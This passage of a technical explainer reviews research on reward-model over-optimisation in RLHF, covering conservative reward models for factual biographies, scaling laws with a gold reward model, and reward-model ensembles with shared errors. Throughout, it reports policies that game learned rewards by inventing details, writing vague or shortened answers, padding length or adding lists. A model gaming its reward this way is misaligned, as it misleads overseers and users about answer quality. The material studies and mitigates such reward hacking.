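The rewards are low because steps 1 and 4 use the same pretrained model, so the model that writes the answers and the model that learns to score them start with the same knowledge. If Llama 2 7B has no information about the mayor, its biography of her will be mostly wrong and the label will be low. The reward model, which is also Llama 2 7B, has no information about her either. Its training examples therefore repeatedly pair unfamiliar subjects with low rewards.

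GPT-3.5's answers break this link. GPT-3.5 may have learned the mayor's party and university, in which case its claims are true and earn high labels. Llama 2 7B cannot recognise them as true, so it can learn from such examples only that confident statements about unfamiliar people tend to be correct.

Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that each dataset contains 1,000 claims that Llama 2 7B cannot assess, of which 200 are true if Llama wrote them and 650 are true if GPT-3.5 did. The best constant prediction of the probability that a claim is true is then 0.2 for Llama's claims and 0.65 for GPT-3.5's. With a reward of +2 for a true claim and −3 for a false one, the first reward model gives the policy an average of −2 points for each claim of this kind, while the second gives it +0.25.

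The word "conservative" is slightly inaccurate for this reward model, because no step in the recipe pushes scores below the true reward. In the example, 0.2 is how often Llama's claims about unknown people are true. The reward model is roughly right on average about the answers the policy writes at the start of training, and it seems cautious only compared with a model that learned from a better-informed writer.

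*Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) describes fine-tuning the reward model, after its ordinary training, to give low rewards to the policy's answers while the policy is trained to earn high ones. The aim is a reward model reliable enough that the policy can maximise its scores without a KL penalty.

### How the experiment worked

For biographies, Kang and colleagues used 104,539 training prompts of the form "Write a biography for [name]" and 5,000 evaluation prompts. For plots, they used 10,000 training prompts and 4,795 evaluation prompts that asked for the premise of a book or film. The target in supervised fine-tuning was the first sentence of the Wikipedia entry.

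Llama 2 7B and GPT-3.5 answered the same prompts. FActScore then counted the true and false claims in 10,000 answers for each reward model on each task.

Each reward model had one part that split an answer into claims and another that predicted whether each claim was true. The reward was the sum of the points for each claim. Such a model can give its default prediction for one claim in a biography and still classify another correctly.

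Both policies started from the supervised model and were trained using PPO with a KL coefficient of 0.5. PPO tightly limited each update, to a change of half a percent in a word's probability. The two runs had the same settings apart from the reward model.

Kang and colleagues measured how unfamiliar a test prompt was by having the pretrained model write two answers and counting the false claims. The average was 0 for *The Hobbit: An Unexpected Journey*, 3 for *The Whales of August* and 6 for *Sam and Friends*.

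### Results

Before using the reward models for training, the researchers tested them on new answers from the supervised model, which is where the policy starts. The true reward fell as the subjects became less familiar. The standard reward model's predictions did not fall nearly enough, so it greatly overestimated the reward for answers about unfamiliar people and titles. The conservative model did not overestimate the reward for these answers.

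The policies differed accordingly. The first and third columns below give the average share of true claims. The other two convert that share into points per claim, with +2 for each true claim and −3 for each false one. These scores are approximate because the published shares are averages.

| Training | Biographies: share true | Points per claim | Plots: share true | Points per claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
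| Supervised only | 0.47 | −0.65 | 0.45 | −0.75 |
| Standard reward model | 0.53 | −0.35 | 0.54 | −0.30 |
| Conservative reward model | 0.64 | +0.20 | 0.80 | +1.00 |

Only training with the conservative reward model raised the share of correct claims above the 60% break-even point. After training with the standard reward model, the average claim still lost points, so an answer with no claims would have had a higher true reward. The shares of correct claims appear only in the 2024 preprint. The version published in 2025 omits them but keeps the charts and the conclusion.

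A policy can raise its share of true claims just by writing less, so true and false claims need to be counted separately. The two reinforcement-learning policies made about the same number of true claims, but the one trained with the conservative reward model made far fewer false claims at every level of unfamiliarity, which accounts for most of its improvement. It also made at least as many true claims as the supervised model. For plots, the shares imply roughly 85 false claims for every 100 true ones with the standard reward model and 25 with the conservative one.

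In one published example, the supervised model was asked about *Sam and Friends* and described a small, yellow, furry dog living with a boy named Jimmy. The conservative policy called it a series of short films featuring puppets. This vaguer answer is right about the puppets but wrong about the format, since *Sam and Friends* was a television series. For *The Whales of August*, the supervised model named a town and gave a cast list, while the conservative policy wrote only that two elderly sisters live together in Maine.

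The answer about *The Hobbit* is less encouraging. The supervised model's answer began with Gandalf visiting Bilbo Baggins at home, which is at least the start of the story. The conservative policy's answer was that Bilbo is a hobbit who lives in the Shire, a peaceful place in Middle-earth, which is accurate but says little about what happens in the film. One example proves little, and the average detail level did not fall. Still, the count gives equal weight to facts about the Shire and facts about the plot, and Kang and colleagues did not measure how useful the answers were.

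### What else could explain the difference

The answers were very short because the supervised targets were single sentences. *Fictitious Synthetic Data Can Improve LLM Factuality via Prerequisite Learning* (Liu, Jaakkola and colleagues, 2024) later reported that the original model's biographies contained only 2.7 claims on average. At a factual precision of 0.64, that is fewer than two true claims per person. A one-sentence biography mostly covers the easier opening facts, such as nationality and profession. The experiment is usually classed as long-form, but it provides little evidence about answers several paragraphs long.

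FActScore was also used both to label the training answers and to evaluate the finished policies. If it wrongly accepts a certain kind of claim, the reward models learn to accept such claims, training makes them more common, and the final evaluation counts them as true. Min and colleagues found that most of ChatGPT's checking errors were wrongly accepted claims. Because both policies were evaluated with the same metric, this casts more doubt on the size of the gain over supervised training than on the ranking of the two reward models.

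Labelling errors may have affected the standard reward model more than the conservative one. FActScore relied on GPT-3.5, which had also written all the answers used to train the standard reward model. If GPT-3.5 tends to mark its own false claims as true, some of those answers received labels that were too high. The standard reward model would then overestimate partly because of bad labels, not only because GPT-3.5 has more factual knowledge than Llama 2 7B.

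The most serious problem for the researchers' interpretation is that the conservative reward model learned from answers like those it later scored. The standard model learned from another writer's answers, which may have differed in wording and length as well as in knowledge. Reward models generally do better on familiar kinds of answers, whether or not they are designed to be conservative.

In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained five reward models on general chat prompts. They varied the share of prompts whose training answers came from the policy itself from 0% to 100%, and took the remaining answers from an existing collection. They used a stronger reward model in place of the true reward.

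| Reward model's training answers | Accuracy on the policy's answers | Accuracy on the existing collection | Spread of scores on the policy's answers (variance) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All from the policy | 66.0% | 63.0% | 0.630 |
| None from the policy | 58.7% | 76.2% | 0.314 |

Accuracy is the share of pairs in which the reward model preferred the better answer. Reward models with high accuracy on the existing collection but low accuracy on the policy's own answers worked poorly for training and tended to cause over-optimisation. None of the five was designed to be conservative.

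The last column matters because reinforcement learning depends on differences between the scores of answers to the same prompt. Training is slow when the reward model gives them all nearly the same score. Razin and colleagues found that even a perfectly accurate reward model whose scores they had squeezed together did worse than less accurate models with a wider spread. The conservative reward model may have both ranked Llama's answers more accurately and separated their scores more clearly. Kang and colleagues report average predicted rewards, which do not show whether it did either.

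*Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) also supports this reading. It treats over-optimisation as a growing mismatch between the answers a reward model learned from and those the policy now writes. Its method periodically retrains the reward model, giving more weight to old answers that the current policy would still be likely to produce. This improved results on summarisation and chatbot tasks. If a reward model's reliability depends on how closely its training answers match the policy's, the conservative reward model should be most reliable at the start of training and become less so as the policy changes.

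These explanations could both be true. GPT-3.5's knowledge is one way its answers differ from Llama's, and the overestimation was greatest on unfamiliar subjects, as the fallback hypothesis predicts. An experimenter could separate the two explanations by keeping GPT-3.5's answers but removing the true claims that Llama 2 7B cannot recognise, which would lower the default for unknown claims without changing the source. In their short-answer experiments, Kang and colleagues changed only the labels on unfamiliar examples, and the reward models' defaults moved as expected. But they did not train policies with those reward models, so the only evidence that a lower default leads to a more accurate policy comes from the biographies and plots.

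### A smaller gain, not a collapse

The standard reward model did not clearly cause over-optimisation in the strict sense, because training with it still improved accuracy over supervised training. The gain was about a third of the conservative model's for biographies and a quarter for plot summaries. The published results cover only finished policies, so they do not show whether accuracy rose steadily, levelled off, or peaked early and then declined.

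Although the policy could earn points by inventing things, there was no collapse. This is probably partly because the standard reward model could still tell many true claims from false ones on familiar subjects. Because the updates were small, training may also have ended well before the policy reached the optimum for its flawed reward. The KL penalty is a less convincing explanation, since in the example of the mayor's university, the invention still became more common with a coefficient of 0.5.

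### A rerun with longer biographies

Liu and colleagues reran the conservative recipe on Llama 3 8B, a newer model, using the original code, as a baseline for their own method. They used the whole opening section of a Wikipedia article as each supervised target, so the biographies contained about 21 claims each. They also tested summaries about diseases and medicines.

| Training | Biographies: correct | Claims | Medical topics: correct | Claims |
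|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised only | 32.70% | 20.8 | 69.94% | 9.2 |
| Conservative reward model | 33.20% | 20.9 | 70.03% | 9.0 |

Accuracy rose by only half a percentage point, compared with 17 points in the original biography experiment. Liu and colleagues attribute the lower accuracy to the longer answers. That explains why the percentages are low, but not why reinforcement learning hardly improved them, since a long biography contains many more false claims that could be removed. When a third of the claims are correct, each claim lowers the reward by about 1.3 points on average. A policy that responded properly to such a reward should have written much less, but this one wrote as much as before.

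The unchanged length suggests that training barely affected the policy, rather than that the policy learned to exploit the reward model. The smaller dataset may be the reason. The training set had 397 people, compared with more than 100,000 in the original, and five sampled answers per person give at most 1,985 labelled biographies, about a fifth of the original number. The rerun is a reason to doubt that the recipe works easily on longer answers. But it had no standard reward model for comparison, so it does not test whether overestimation is the more harmful error.

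Liu and colleagues also made the evaluation stricter by adding a filter that kept only objective and concrete claims. In early tests, they had noticed models raising their FActScore with generic claims, for example that a person "continues to influence and inspire new generations". Without such a filter, a conservative reward model could encourage these claims, because a vague compliment safely earns 2 points when the language model knows nothing about the person.

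A later method, *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025), also fits the reward to the base model's knowledge, but adds a checklist of facts that the answer should include. Leaving out a listed fact therefore lowers the reward, whereas under the +2 and −3 reward an answer with no claims scores 0 regardless of the model's knowledge.

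## Ensembles of reward models tested against a simulated true reward

Finding out whether the true reward peaks and then falls during training requires measuring it at many points in a run, which is expensive if people do the judging. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, avoided the expense by using a large reward model instead of human judges. Other researchers have since used the same set-up to test ensembles, in which several reward models jointly supply the reward.

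These experiments used general instructions, and the large model scored the overall quality of each answer. Nobody checked individual claims, so the results show how a policy exploits a learned reward model but do not measure factual accuracy.

### A large reward model as the judge

Gao and colleagues used the six-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT project as a stand-in judge, which they call the gold model. A policy generated pairs of answers to the same prompts, and the answer with the higher gold score counted as preferred. The researchers made 100,000 of these comparisons, set a tenth aside for testing, and used the rest to train smaller reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimised answers for a small model's score and tracked how the gold score changed.

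They did this with both PPO and best-of-n sampling. Best-of-n sampling leaves the policy unchanged. The policy writes n answers, and the reward model picks the one it scores highest. A larger n means stronger selection, and the KL divergence from the original policy is log n − (n − 1)/n, which is 5.9 for 1,000 answers and 10.0 for 60,000.

One prompt was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With n = 10, a small reward model selected "A sponge", which had a gold score of 0.48. With n = 100, it selected an answer about a tornado, which it scored at 0.90 and the gold model scored at −0.34. With n = 30,000, it selected a definition of a pothole, and the gold score rose to 0.55. Results for single prompts are noisy, and the decline in gold score is clear only in averages. The gold model is also imperfect, since it scored the pothole definition above the correct answer, a sponge.

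### The two curves

Let d be the square root of the KL divergence, and R(d) the average gold score, set to zero for the original policy. The curves that fitted best were

best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

α describes how quickly the gold score rises at first, and β describes how strongly the gains weaken as the policy moves away from its starting point. Each method has its own values of α and β, which also depend on the reward model. Gao and colleagues chose the formulas because they fitted the data, without deriving them from a theory. They chose the best-of-n formula using results up to n = 1,000, and it then predicted the scores up to n = 60,000. The formula for reinforcement learning cannot hold at the start, where its slope is infinite.

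The gold score peaks where its slope is zero. For best-of-n, the peak is at d = α/(2β), where the gold score is α²/(4β). For reinforcement learning, it is at d = exp(α/β − 1), where the gold score is β × exp(α/β − 1). With α = 1 and β = 0.2, for example, the best-of-n gold score peaks at 1.25 when d = 2.5, which takes about 1,400 answers per prompt. The score returns to zero at d = 5, which would take about 200 billion answers per prompt. In practice, best-of-n therefore seldom goes far past its peak, but reinforcement learning can, because each update starts from the policy that the previous update produced.

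Gao and colleagues connect α with the effect described earlier, in which optimisation selects answers that the reward model overrates by chance. In the simple normal model, this effect slows the rise of the true reward but cannot reverse it. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall in true reward, and most of β, to answers that no longer resemble the reward model's training data.

### What moved the peak

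Larger reward models gave higher peak gold scores. In reinforcement learning, one value of α fitted all sizes, while β fell smoothly as the number of parameters grew. More training data also helped, but α and β did not vary as regularly with the amount of data. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Using four times as many comparisons improved the gold score, but making four passes over the same comparisons did not.

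A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less from training than one with 1.2 billion, but the gold scores of both peaked at almost the same KL divergence. The KL penalty limited how far a policy diverged, much as stopping the run early would have done, but didn't raise the gold score it reached at a given divergence. Gao and colleagues warn that this finding about the penalty may depend heavily on the training settings.

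### What later work has revised

The missing rule for data came four years later. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, argue that the best achievable gain grows roughly as

√min(log M, K)

where M is the number of comparisons and K the KL divergence allowed. The reasoning is fairly simple if the true rewards of answers follow a normal distribution. The best of n answers then lies about √(2 log n) standard deviations above the average. M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers, so no method can learn enough from them to do better than pick the best of those. A policy with a small K cannot concentrate on the best answers even if it knows which they are. Beyond a K of about log M, moving further brings no benefit and risks over-optimisation.

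Aouad and colleagues tested the claim about data with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion. They increased the number of comparisons, M, from 600 to 300,000 and recorded the highest gold score that best-of-n reached. For the smallest reward model, √log M explained 99.2% of the variation in that score, compared with 80.3% for √M. But log M explained 99.0%, so this result barely distinguishes the two logarithmic forms. The evidence for √log M was clearer with the larger reward models. Under either form, the gain grows slowly as data is added. If it were proportional to √log M, going from 3,000 comparisons to 300,000 would raise it by only a quarter. The experiments covered best-of-n and a reweighting of sampled answers, but no policy training.

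Larger reward models are not always more robust. *HARVE* (2026) tested eight open reward models with 0.6 to 20 billion parameters on pairs of a good answer and one that exploited a known weakness. The models scored the good answer higher in 67.5% to 84.1% of cases, and the 20-billion-parameter model did worse than several smaller ones on most kinds of exploit. The eight models came from different developers and families, so this doesn't contradict the trend Gao and colleagues found when they varied only size. But people choosing between such models can't judge their robustness by size.

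Gao and colleagues had also made a prediction about retraining the reward model on the policy's newer answers. Suppose training covers a total distance d in k equal rounds, with a fresh reward model for each and the same α and β throughout. Each round then gains (d/k)(α − β log(d/k)), and the total is

d(α − β log d + β log k)

Retraining over k rounds adds βd log k to the gold score. By this formula, the second, third and fourth rounds would add 0.69, 0.41 and 0.29 times βd. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran four rounds with small models and found a similar slowdown, with progress levelling off after about three. The gap between the reward model's score and the gold score narrowed with each round, but some over-optimisation remained. In the first round, the gold score fell below zero at a KL divergence of around 200, while after four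 rounds it stayed positive. The match with the formula is loose, because the most reliable variant restarted the policy from the supervised model each time and trained the reward model on all the comparisons collected so far. When training instead continued from a policy that had already over-optimised, the policy often failed to recover.

### Five reward models and three ways to combine them

Retraining requires new labels, whereas an ensemble is meant to make better use of existing ones. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) trained five reward models on the same comparisons with the same settings. Only the random seed differed, which changed the initial values of the final scoring layer and the order of the training examples. Ideally, the five models learn the same real patterns but make different mistakes.

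Let R₁ to R_k be the members' scores for an answer. Coste and colleagues tried three rewards:

mean: R_mean = (1/k) Σ Rᵢ

worst case: R_min = min Rᵢ

variance penalty: R_var = R_mean − λ × (1/k) Σ (Rᵢ − R_mean)²

The last of these subtracts more when the members disagree, and λ sets how much.

Suppose the policy has written two biographies of a minor politician. One mentions a made-up national prize. Four of the five reward models in the ensemble give it 1 point, but the fifth has learned to reward mentions of prizes and gives it 6. The other biography is short and accurate, and the five models give it 1.3, 1.4, 1.5, 1.6 and 1.7.

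| Reward | Invented prize | Accurate |
|---|---|---|
| Fifth member alone | 6 | 1.7 |
| Mean | 2 | 1.5 |
| Worst case | 1 | 1.3 |
| Variance penalty, λ = 0.5 | 0 | 1.49 |

Taking the mean reduces the effect of the fifth member's error but still ranks the invention above the accurate biography. The worst case and the variance penalty both rank the accurate biography higher, but they can underrate accurate text when one member scores it too low. If four members correctly gave 6 to a detailed, accurate biography and one mistakenly gave it 1, the worst case would score it 1, the same as the invention. The variance penalty would score it 3, which keeps some of the information in the other four scores.

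None of these rules helps when all five reward models give the invented prize a score of 6. Eisenstein and colleagues studied this problem on factual summaries, among other tasks.

### What the ensembles achieved

Coste and colleagues used a gold model with 7 billion parameters, a policy with 1.4 billion and, in most tests, reward models with 44 million. Because human labellers often disagree, they ran each test both with the gold model's labels unchanged and with a quarter of them flipped.

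In best-of-n sampling with up to 12,500 answers, all three rules for combining reward models (the mean, the worst case and the variance penalty) raised the final gold score over that of a single reward model, by up to about 30% with clean labels and 75% with noisy ones. The worst case and the variance penalty showed no over-optimisation, but the mean did when the labels were noisy.

PPO was harder to control. With no KL penalty, the worst case and the variance penalty reduced over-optimisation but did not remove it. Adding a KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.01 prevented it without noticeably lowering the gold score. A single reward model needed a coefficient of 0.2, twenty times as large, and the policy then improved much less. In a longer run of 10,000 steps with an ensemble, noisy labels and the 0.01 coefficient, the gold score stayed close to its best level.

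The members' disagreement during PPO helps explain the difference between the rules. With noisy labels, the variance of their scores grew about 2.5-fold when the policy maximised the mean, but only by about 20% under the variance penalty. Maximising the mean evidently led the policy towards answers that some members overrated. *Pessimism's Paradox* (2026) also describes how a policy trained on an ensemble's mean quickly finds answers that only some members overrate.

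The gains look smaller as win rates than as percentage improvements. In best-of-n with noisy labels, the gold model scored the ensembles' answers higher than a single reward model's about 58% of the time, whichever rule combined the members' scores. For PPO with the variance penalty, the win rate was 63%. With the smallest reward models, which had 7 million parameters, PPO on the ensemble's mean score won 50.8% of the time, which is about chance. Going from three members to four helped noticeably, but a fifth added little.

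The same gold model supplied the labels and the final scores, so any text it wrongly scores highly counts as good in both places. One published example shows factual errors that this evaluation can miss. Asked for the airport closest to Seattle, the PPO policy trained on a single reward model kept repeating that Seattle-Tacoma is a major hub. The ensemble policies wrote more varied and readable answers, and Coste and colleagues count the conservative ones among the strong results. But the airport is about 14 miles south of the city, and the worst-case policy put it 43 miles away, while the variance-penalty policy put it 70 miles east. The worst-case policy also listed an aquarium in California as a nearby attraction. The ensembles removed the repetition, which the gold model could evidently penalise, but their answers still contained invented details.

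### Cheaper ensembles

Five separate reward models take five times the memory and computing time of one. Ensembles can reduce this mainly by sharing the large network that processes the answer. *Improving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Efficient Reward Model Ensemble* (2024) describes two designs. In the first, the members share the whole network and each has only its own final layer, or head. For a model the size of Llama 2 7B, a head has around 4,000 parameters, so extra members need almost no additional memory or computing time. In the second, each member also has a low-rank adapter, a small set of trainable weights added to the shared network. This takes more memory and computing time but lets the members process the text differently.

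*Scalable Ensembling for Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (Ahmed, Rafailov and colleagues, 2024) compared an ensemble of three complete reward models with an ensemble of three heads on a shared network. Both ensembles used the lowest of their three scores. The reward models had 1.3 billion parameters and the gold model had 6.7 billion. The two ensembles reached similar gold scores, and both avoided the decline that occurred with ordinary PPO.

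Another option is to average the parameters of several reward models, which leaves only one model to run but loses the disagreement between models that a variance penalty needs. Wolf and colleagues tried this with the reward models from successive rounds and found little difference from averaging the scores or simply using the newest model. Using the worst-case or mean score worked considerably better when the reward models were enlarged from 70 to 160 million parameters, and came close to the results of training one model on all the data.

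Ensemble members that share a pretrained model risk making similar mistakes. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) cites a 2022 experiment by Gleave and Irving in which the members' disagreement was only weakly related to their actual errors. Gleave and Irving attribute this partly to fine-tuning every member from the same language model. Coste and colleagues also fine-tuned all their members from one model, and their ensembles still worked, so weak disagreement may be enough for some errors. It looks less promising for facts, because five copies of one pretrained model lack the same facts about the minor politician and, if they learned from the same labels, should fall back on much the same default.

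### How large the penalty should be

Coste and colleagues chose λ by trial and found that a wide range of values worked. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive a value instead. They imagine an adversary who may shift weight towards the members with the lowest scores, but pays a charge of β times the KL divergence for doing so. The resulting reward is

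−β log((1/k) Σ exp(−Rᵢ/β))

When β is very large, shifting weight is penalised so heavily that the formula gives the mean. As β approaches zero, it gives the lowest score. If the scores follow a normal distribution, it equals the mean minus the variance divided by 2β, which is the variance penalty with λ = 1/(2β).

For the biography with the invented prize and β = 0.5, the exact formula gives 1.11, just above the lowest score. The variance penalty with the matching λ of 1 gives 2 − 4 = −2, which is lower than any member's score. The approximation is much too harsh here because one outlier among five scores is far from a normal distribution. Five scores also give a poor estimate of the variance, with a typical error of about 71%. Hahami and colleagues still recommend the variance penalty for small ensembles, because the finer features of the distribution are even harder to estimate.

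The paper offers no experiments, and its recommended λ can be much larger than the values Coste and colleagues used. If β is also the KL coefficient, as Hahami and colleagues assume for simplicity, a coefficient of 0.01 calls for λ = 50. Coste and colleagues got good results with λ = 0.1 and 0.5. Hahami and colleagues allow that β and the KL coefficient need not be equal, and suggest that a freely chosen λ may compensate for badly calibrated variances.

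Some newer methods estimate uncertainty without an ensemble. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2026) uses a single reward model that gives an interval around each score. During GRPO, an answer with a wide interval has less influence on the update, so an odd answer with a suspiciously high score has almost no effect on it. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) penalises reward that comes from internal features about which the supervised model's answers provide little evidence.

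### A larger test, and answers outside the training data

Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*, tested ensembles on a larger scale. Their policy had 7 billion parameters, the gold model 8 billion and the reward models between 774 million and 2.7 billion. Ensembles of four reward models, using either the worst case or a variance penalty, still over-optimised. This need not conflict with the earlier results, because Dai and colleagues tested the KL penalty separately from ensembles, while Coste and colleagues needed to combine the two to stop over-optimisation completely.

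Dai and colleagues trace the failure to answers unlike those in the reward model's training data, which all four ensemble members may score too highly. They trained the reward model both to score its training answers and to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in them. They counted a token as unsupported if the training answers made it implausible at that point, and an answer as unsupported if it contained any such token. The reward model agreed with the gold model on 75.9% of comparisons involving supported answers but only 58.1% of those involving unsupported ones, which became more common during training. Their method gives every unsupported token the lowest possible value and leaves the values of supported tokens unchanged. With this method, the gold score kept rising at all three reward-model sizes.

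This would probably catch the endless repetition about Seattle's airport sooner than the wrong distance. A false birth year is as plausible a continuation of "She was born in" as the true one, so a test of token plausibility can do little to distinguish them.

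## Ensembles on factual summaries and the problem of shared errors

An ensemble helps only if its members make different mistakes. Coste and colleagues varied only the fine-tuning seed, so their five reward models shared all their pretrained knowledge. Eisenstein and colleagues varied the pretraining as well. One of their three tasks rewards factual accuracy, which makes their experiment the closest test so far of ensembles on facts. Ensembles helped clearly on the other two tasks but only slightly on the factual one.

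### Twenty-five reward models per task

The reward models were versions of T5, a Google language model that learns by filling gaps in text. Eisenstein and colleagues pretrained five from scratch at each of three sizes (220 million, 770 million and 3 billion parameters). The five differed only in their random seed, which set the starting weights and, because pretraining stopped before a full pass through the collection of web text, the sample each model saw. They then fine-tuned every model five times for each task, which gave 25 reward models per task at each size.

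The study used two kinds of ensemble, each with five members. In a pretrain ensemble, every member has a different pretraining seed. In a fine-tune ensemble, all five members start from the same pretrained model and differ only in the fine-tuning seed.

Two of the tasks used human preferences, one between summaries of Reddit posts and the other between chatbot replies. In the third, XSum/NLI, the reward models scored whether a summary follows from its news article. They had been trained on natural language inference (NLI), the task of deciding whether one text follows from another.

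When reward models are trained on preference data, the loss depends only on the difference between two answers' scores, so adding a constant to all of a model's scores for a prompt leaves the loss unchanged. The lowest of an ensemble's five scores might therefore come from whichever model had the lowest constant. Eisenstein and colleagues added a small penalty on the squared sum of the two scores, which keeps them centred near zero. The news task did not need this penalty because its training examples had individual labels.

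They evaluated the results with a larger T5 model fine-tuned on the same data as the reward models. For the two preference tasks, they also had PaLM 2, a separate Google model not trained on those preferences, choose the better of two answers.

### Agreement on familiar data, disagreement after selection

The 25 reward models were almost equally accurate on held-out examples from the training data. At the largest size, their average accuracy was 71.4% on Reddit summaries and 91.3% on the news task, with standard deviations of 0.8 and 0.5 percentage points.

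The reward models agreed much less about which of a policy's answers was best. When two of the largest reward models each chose the best of the same 16 Reddit summaries, they picked the same one 57% of the time if they shared a pretrained model and 40% if they did not. Random choices would match about 6% of the time.

When a reward model chose the best of 64 candidate summaries, it gave its choice an average score of 2.88. Reward models from the same pretraining gave that summary 2.63, and those from other pretrainings gave it 2.35. So about half of the drop from 2.88 to 2.35 appears only when the pretraining differs. For the two smaller sizes, the share was over 70%. A fine-tune ensemble cannot detect this part of the error because all its members share it.

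As the policy trained on Reddit summaries with reinforcement learning, the reward models' rankings of its answers became even less similar, especially when the KL penalty was weak and the reward models' pretraining differed.

### Different pretraining helps with human preferences

Pretrain ensembles did best in best-of-n sampling on both preference tasks. With the largest reward models and 64 candidate summaries of each Reddit post, the evaluator preferred the selected summary to the supervised model's in 90.0% of cases for a pretrain ensemble, 87.3% for a fine-tune ensemble and 85.3% for a single reward model. The ensemble figures use the mean of the members' scores, but combining the scores differently made little difference.

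In reinforcement learning, the differences were largest when the reward models were small. The table shows the evaluator's average score on the chatbot task when the reward models had 220 million parameters and the ensemble's reward was the mean of its members' rewards. Each score comes from a separately trained policy, and β is the KL coefficient.

| Reward | β = 0.1 | β = 0.05 | β = 0.025 |
|---|---|---|---|
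| Single reward model | 1.43 | 1.03 | −0.35 |
| Fine-tune ensemble | 1.50 | 1.50 | 0.04 |
| Pretrain ensemble | 1.51 | 1.75 | 1.22 |

All three rows show over-optimisation as the KL penalty weakens, but it starts later and does less damage with the pretrain ensemble. Different pretraining gave almost no advantage over different fine-tuning on Reddit summaries with the largest reward models and the weakest penalty. There, the mean of a pretrain ensemble gave 2.37 and the mean of a fine-tune ensemble 2.36, against 1.73 for a single reward model.

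PaLM 2 also preferred the ensembles' answers, but its judgements showed more over-optimisation than the T5 evaluator's did. Its win rates for policies trained by reinforcement learning fell as those policies moved further from the starting model. The T5 evaluator was trained on the same preference data as the reward models, so it probably shared some of their errors and missed part of the decline.

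Pretraining five models takes a lot of compute, although Eisenstein and colleagues have released the 15 they pretrained. Ensembles that need less compute also seem to benefit from diversity. *UMM-RM* (2025) cites a comparison in which members with their own low-rank adapters resisted over-optimisation better than members that differed only in their final layer.

### News summaries become shorter and vaguer

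On XSum/NLI, both kinds of ensemble performed only slightly better than a single reward model and differed little from each other. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that every reward model led the policy to the same simple strategy of writing short summaries. With each member of a pretrain ensemble, and with the ensemble itself, the summaries quickly became shorter and contained fewer numbers.

One article in the dataset reports that a former defender for Reading, an English football club, appeared in court with his three brothers and denied a fraud charge. It gives their ages, the name of the charity involved and the month of the trial. The summary "A former footballer has appeared in court" follows from the article but leaves out almost everything a reader would want to know.

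Summaries with few claims have an advantage even if the judge makes no mistakes, because each added claim can only lower the chance that the whole summary is faithful. If each claim independently has a 90% chance of following from the article, a summary with two claims is entirely faithful 81% of the time, and one with six claims 53% of the time.

Eisenstein and colleagues count this as reward hacking, but it may not be over-optimisation in the strict sense, because even a perfect judge of faithfulness might prefer the short summaries. If so, the problem is that the reward ignores detail, and no ensemble of faithfulness judges could correct it. Chen and colleagues later saw policies drop detail under rewards based on checking each claim. It is unclear from the published results whether the short summaries were more faithful, since the only evaluator on this task was the larger T5 model, trained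 on the same inference data.

The preference tasks provide better evidence of shared mistakes. In the preference data, only about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected chatbot replies were lists. After reinforcement learning, the share rose to roughly half for three of the five ensemble members and for the ensemble itself. Summaries of Reddit posts doubled in length and copied longer passages from the posts. People had slightly preferred longer summaries, but the policy's summaries were far longer than was typical in the data.

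### Five scores that are wrong in the same direction

Suppose again that a policy has written two biographies of a minor politician, one short and accurate and one with an invented national prize. This time all five reward models have learned to score biographies too highly when they mention prizes.

| | Invented prize | Accurate |
|---|---|---|
| True reward | 1.0 | 1.5 |
| Five scores | 5.8, 5.9, 6.0, 6.1, 6.2 | 1.3, 1.4, 1.5, 1.6, 1.7 |
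| Mean | 6.0 | 1.5 |
| Worst case | 5.8 | 1.3 |
| Variance of the scores | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Variance penalty, λ = 0.5 | 5.99 | 1.49 |

Every rule ranks the invented biography first. A larger variance penalty would not help, because the ensemble members disagree by the same small amount about each biography, so the penalty lowers both scores equally.

*Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* gives the general relationship. Write each member's error as c + uᵢ, where c is common to all k members and the uᵢ are independent of c and of one another. Then

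variance of the mean score's error = Var(c) + Var(u)/k

average disagreement = ((k − 1)/k) × Var(u)

Disagreement does not depend on the shared error c. With five members and individual errors of variance Var(u) = 1, disagreement averages 0.8 whether Var(c) is 0 or 4, but the variance of the mean's error rises from 0.2 to 4.2. No statistic computed from the scores alone can reveal the shared error, because scores near 6 are equally consistent with a biography that deserves 6 and with one that deserves 1 but that every member overrates by 5. Telling these apart requires evidence from outside the ensemble or an assumption about how the errors arise.

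Shared errors become more likely as reinforcement learning pushes the policy away from the training data. Eisenstein and colleagues point to earlier research in which ensembles of neural networks estimated uncertainty well for cases that were hard to classify, but were overconfident about inputs far from the training examples.

A simple example, modelled on the longer Reddit summaries, shows how this can happen. Suppose five reward models all reward length, adding 0.9, 1.0, 1.0, 1.0 and 1.1 points for every ten extra words. For a summary with 50 extra words, they add between 4.5 and 5.5 points. The mean is 5 and the variance is 0.1, so a variance penalty with λ = 0.5 subtracts only 0.05 points. The penalty is small because all five models reward length by similar amounts. The variance grows with the square of the number of extra words, so the penalty does eventually discourage adding more,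 but only after about 2,500 extra words.

### What averaging removes in theory

In *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026) prove when averaging reward models should work. They assume that the ensemble's members come from independent training runs of the same kind, all scores are bounded, the ensemble's reward is the plain mean of its members' scores, and the policy reaches the exact optimum of the KL-penalised objective.

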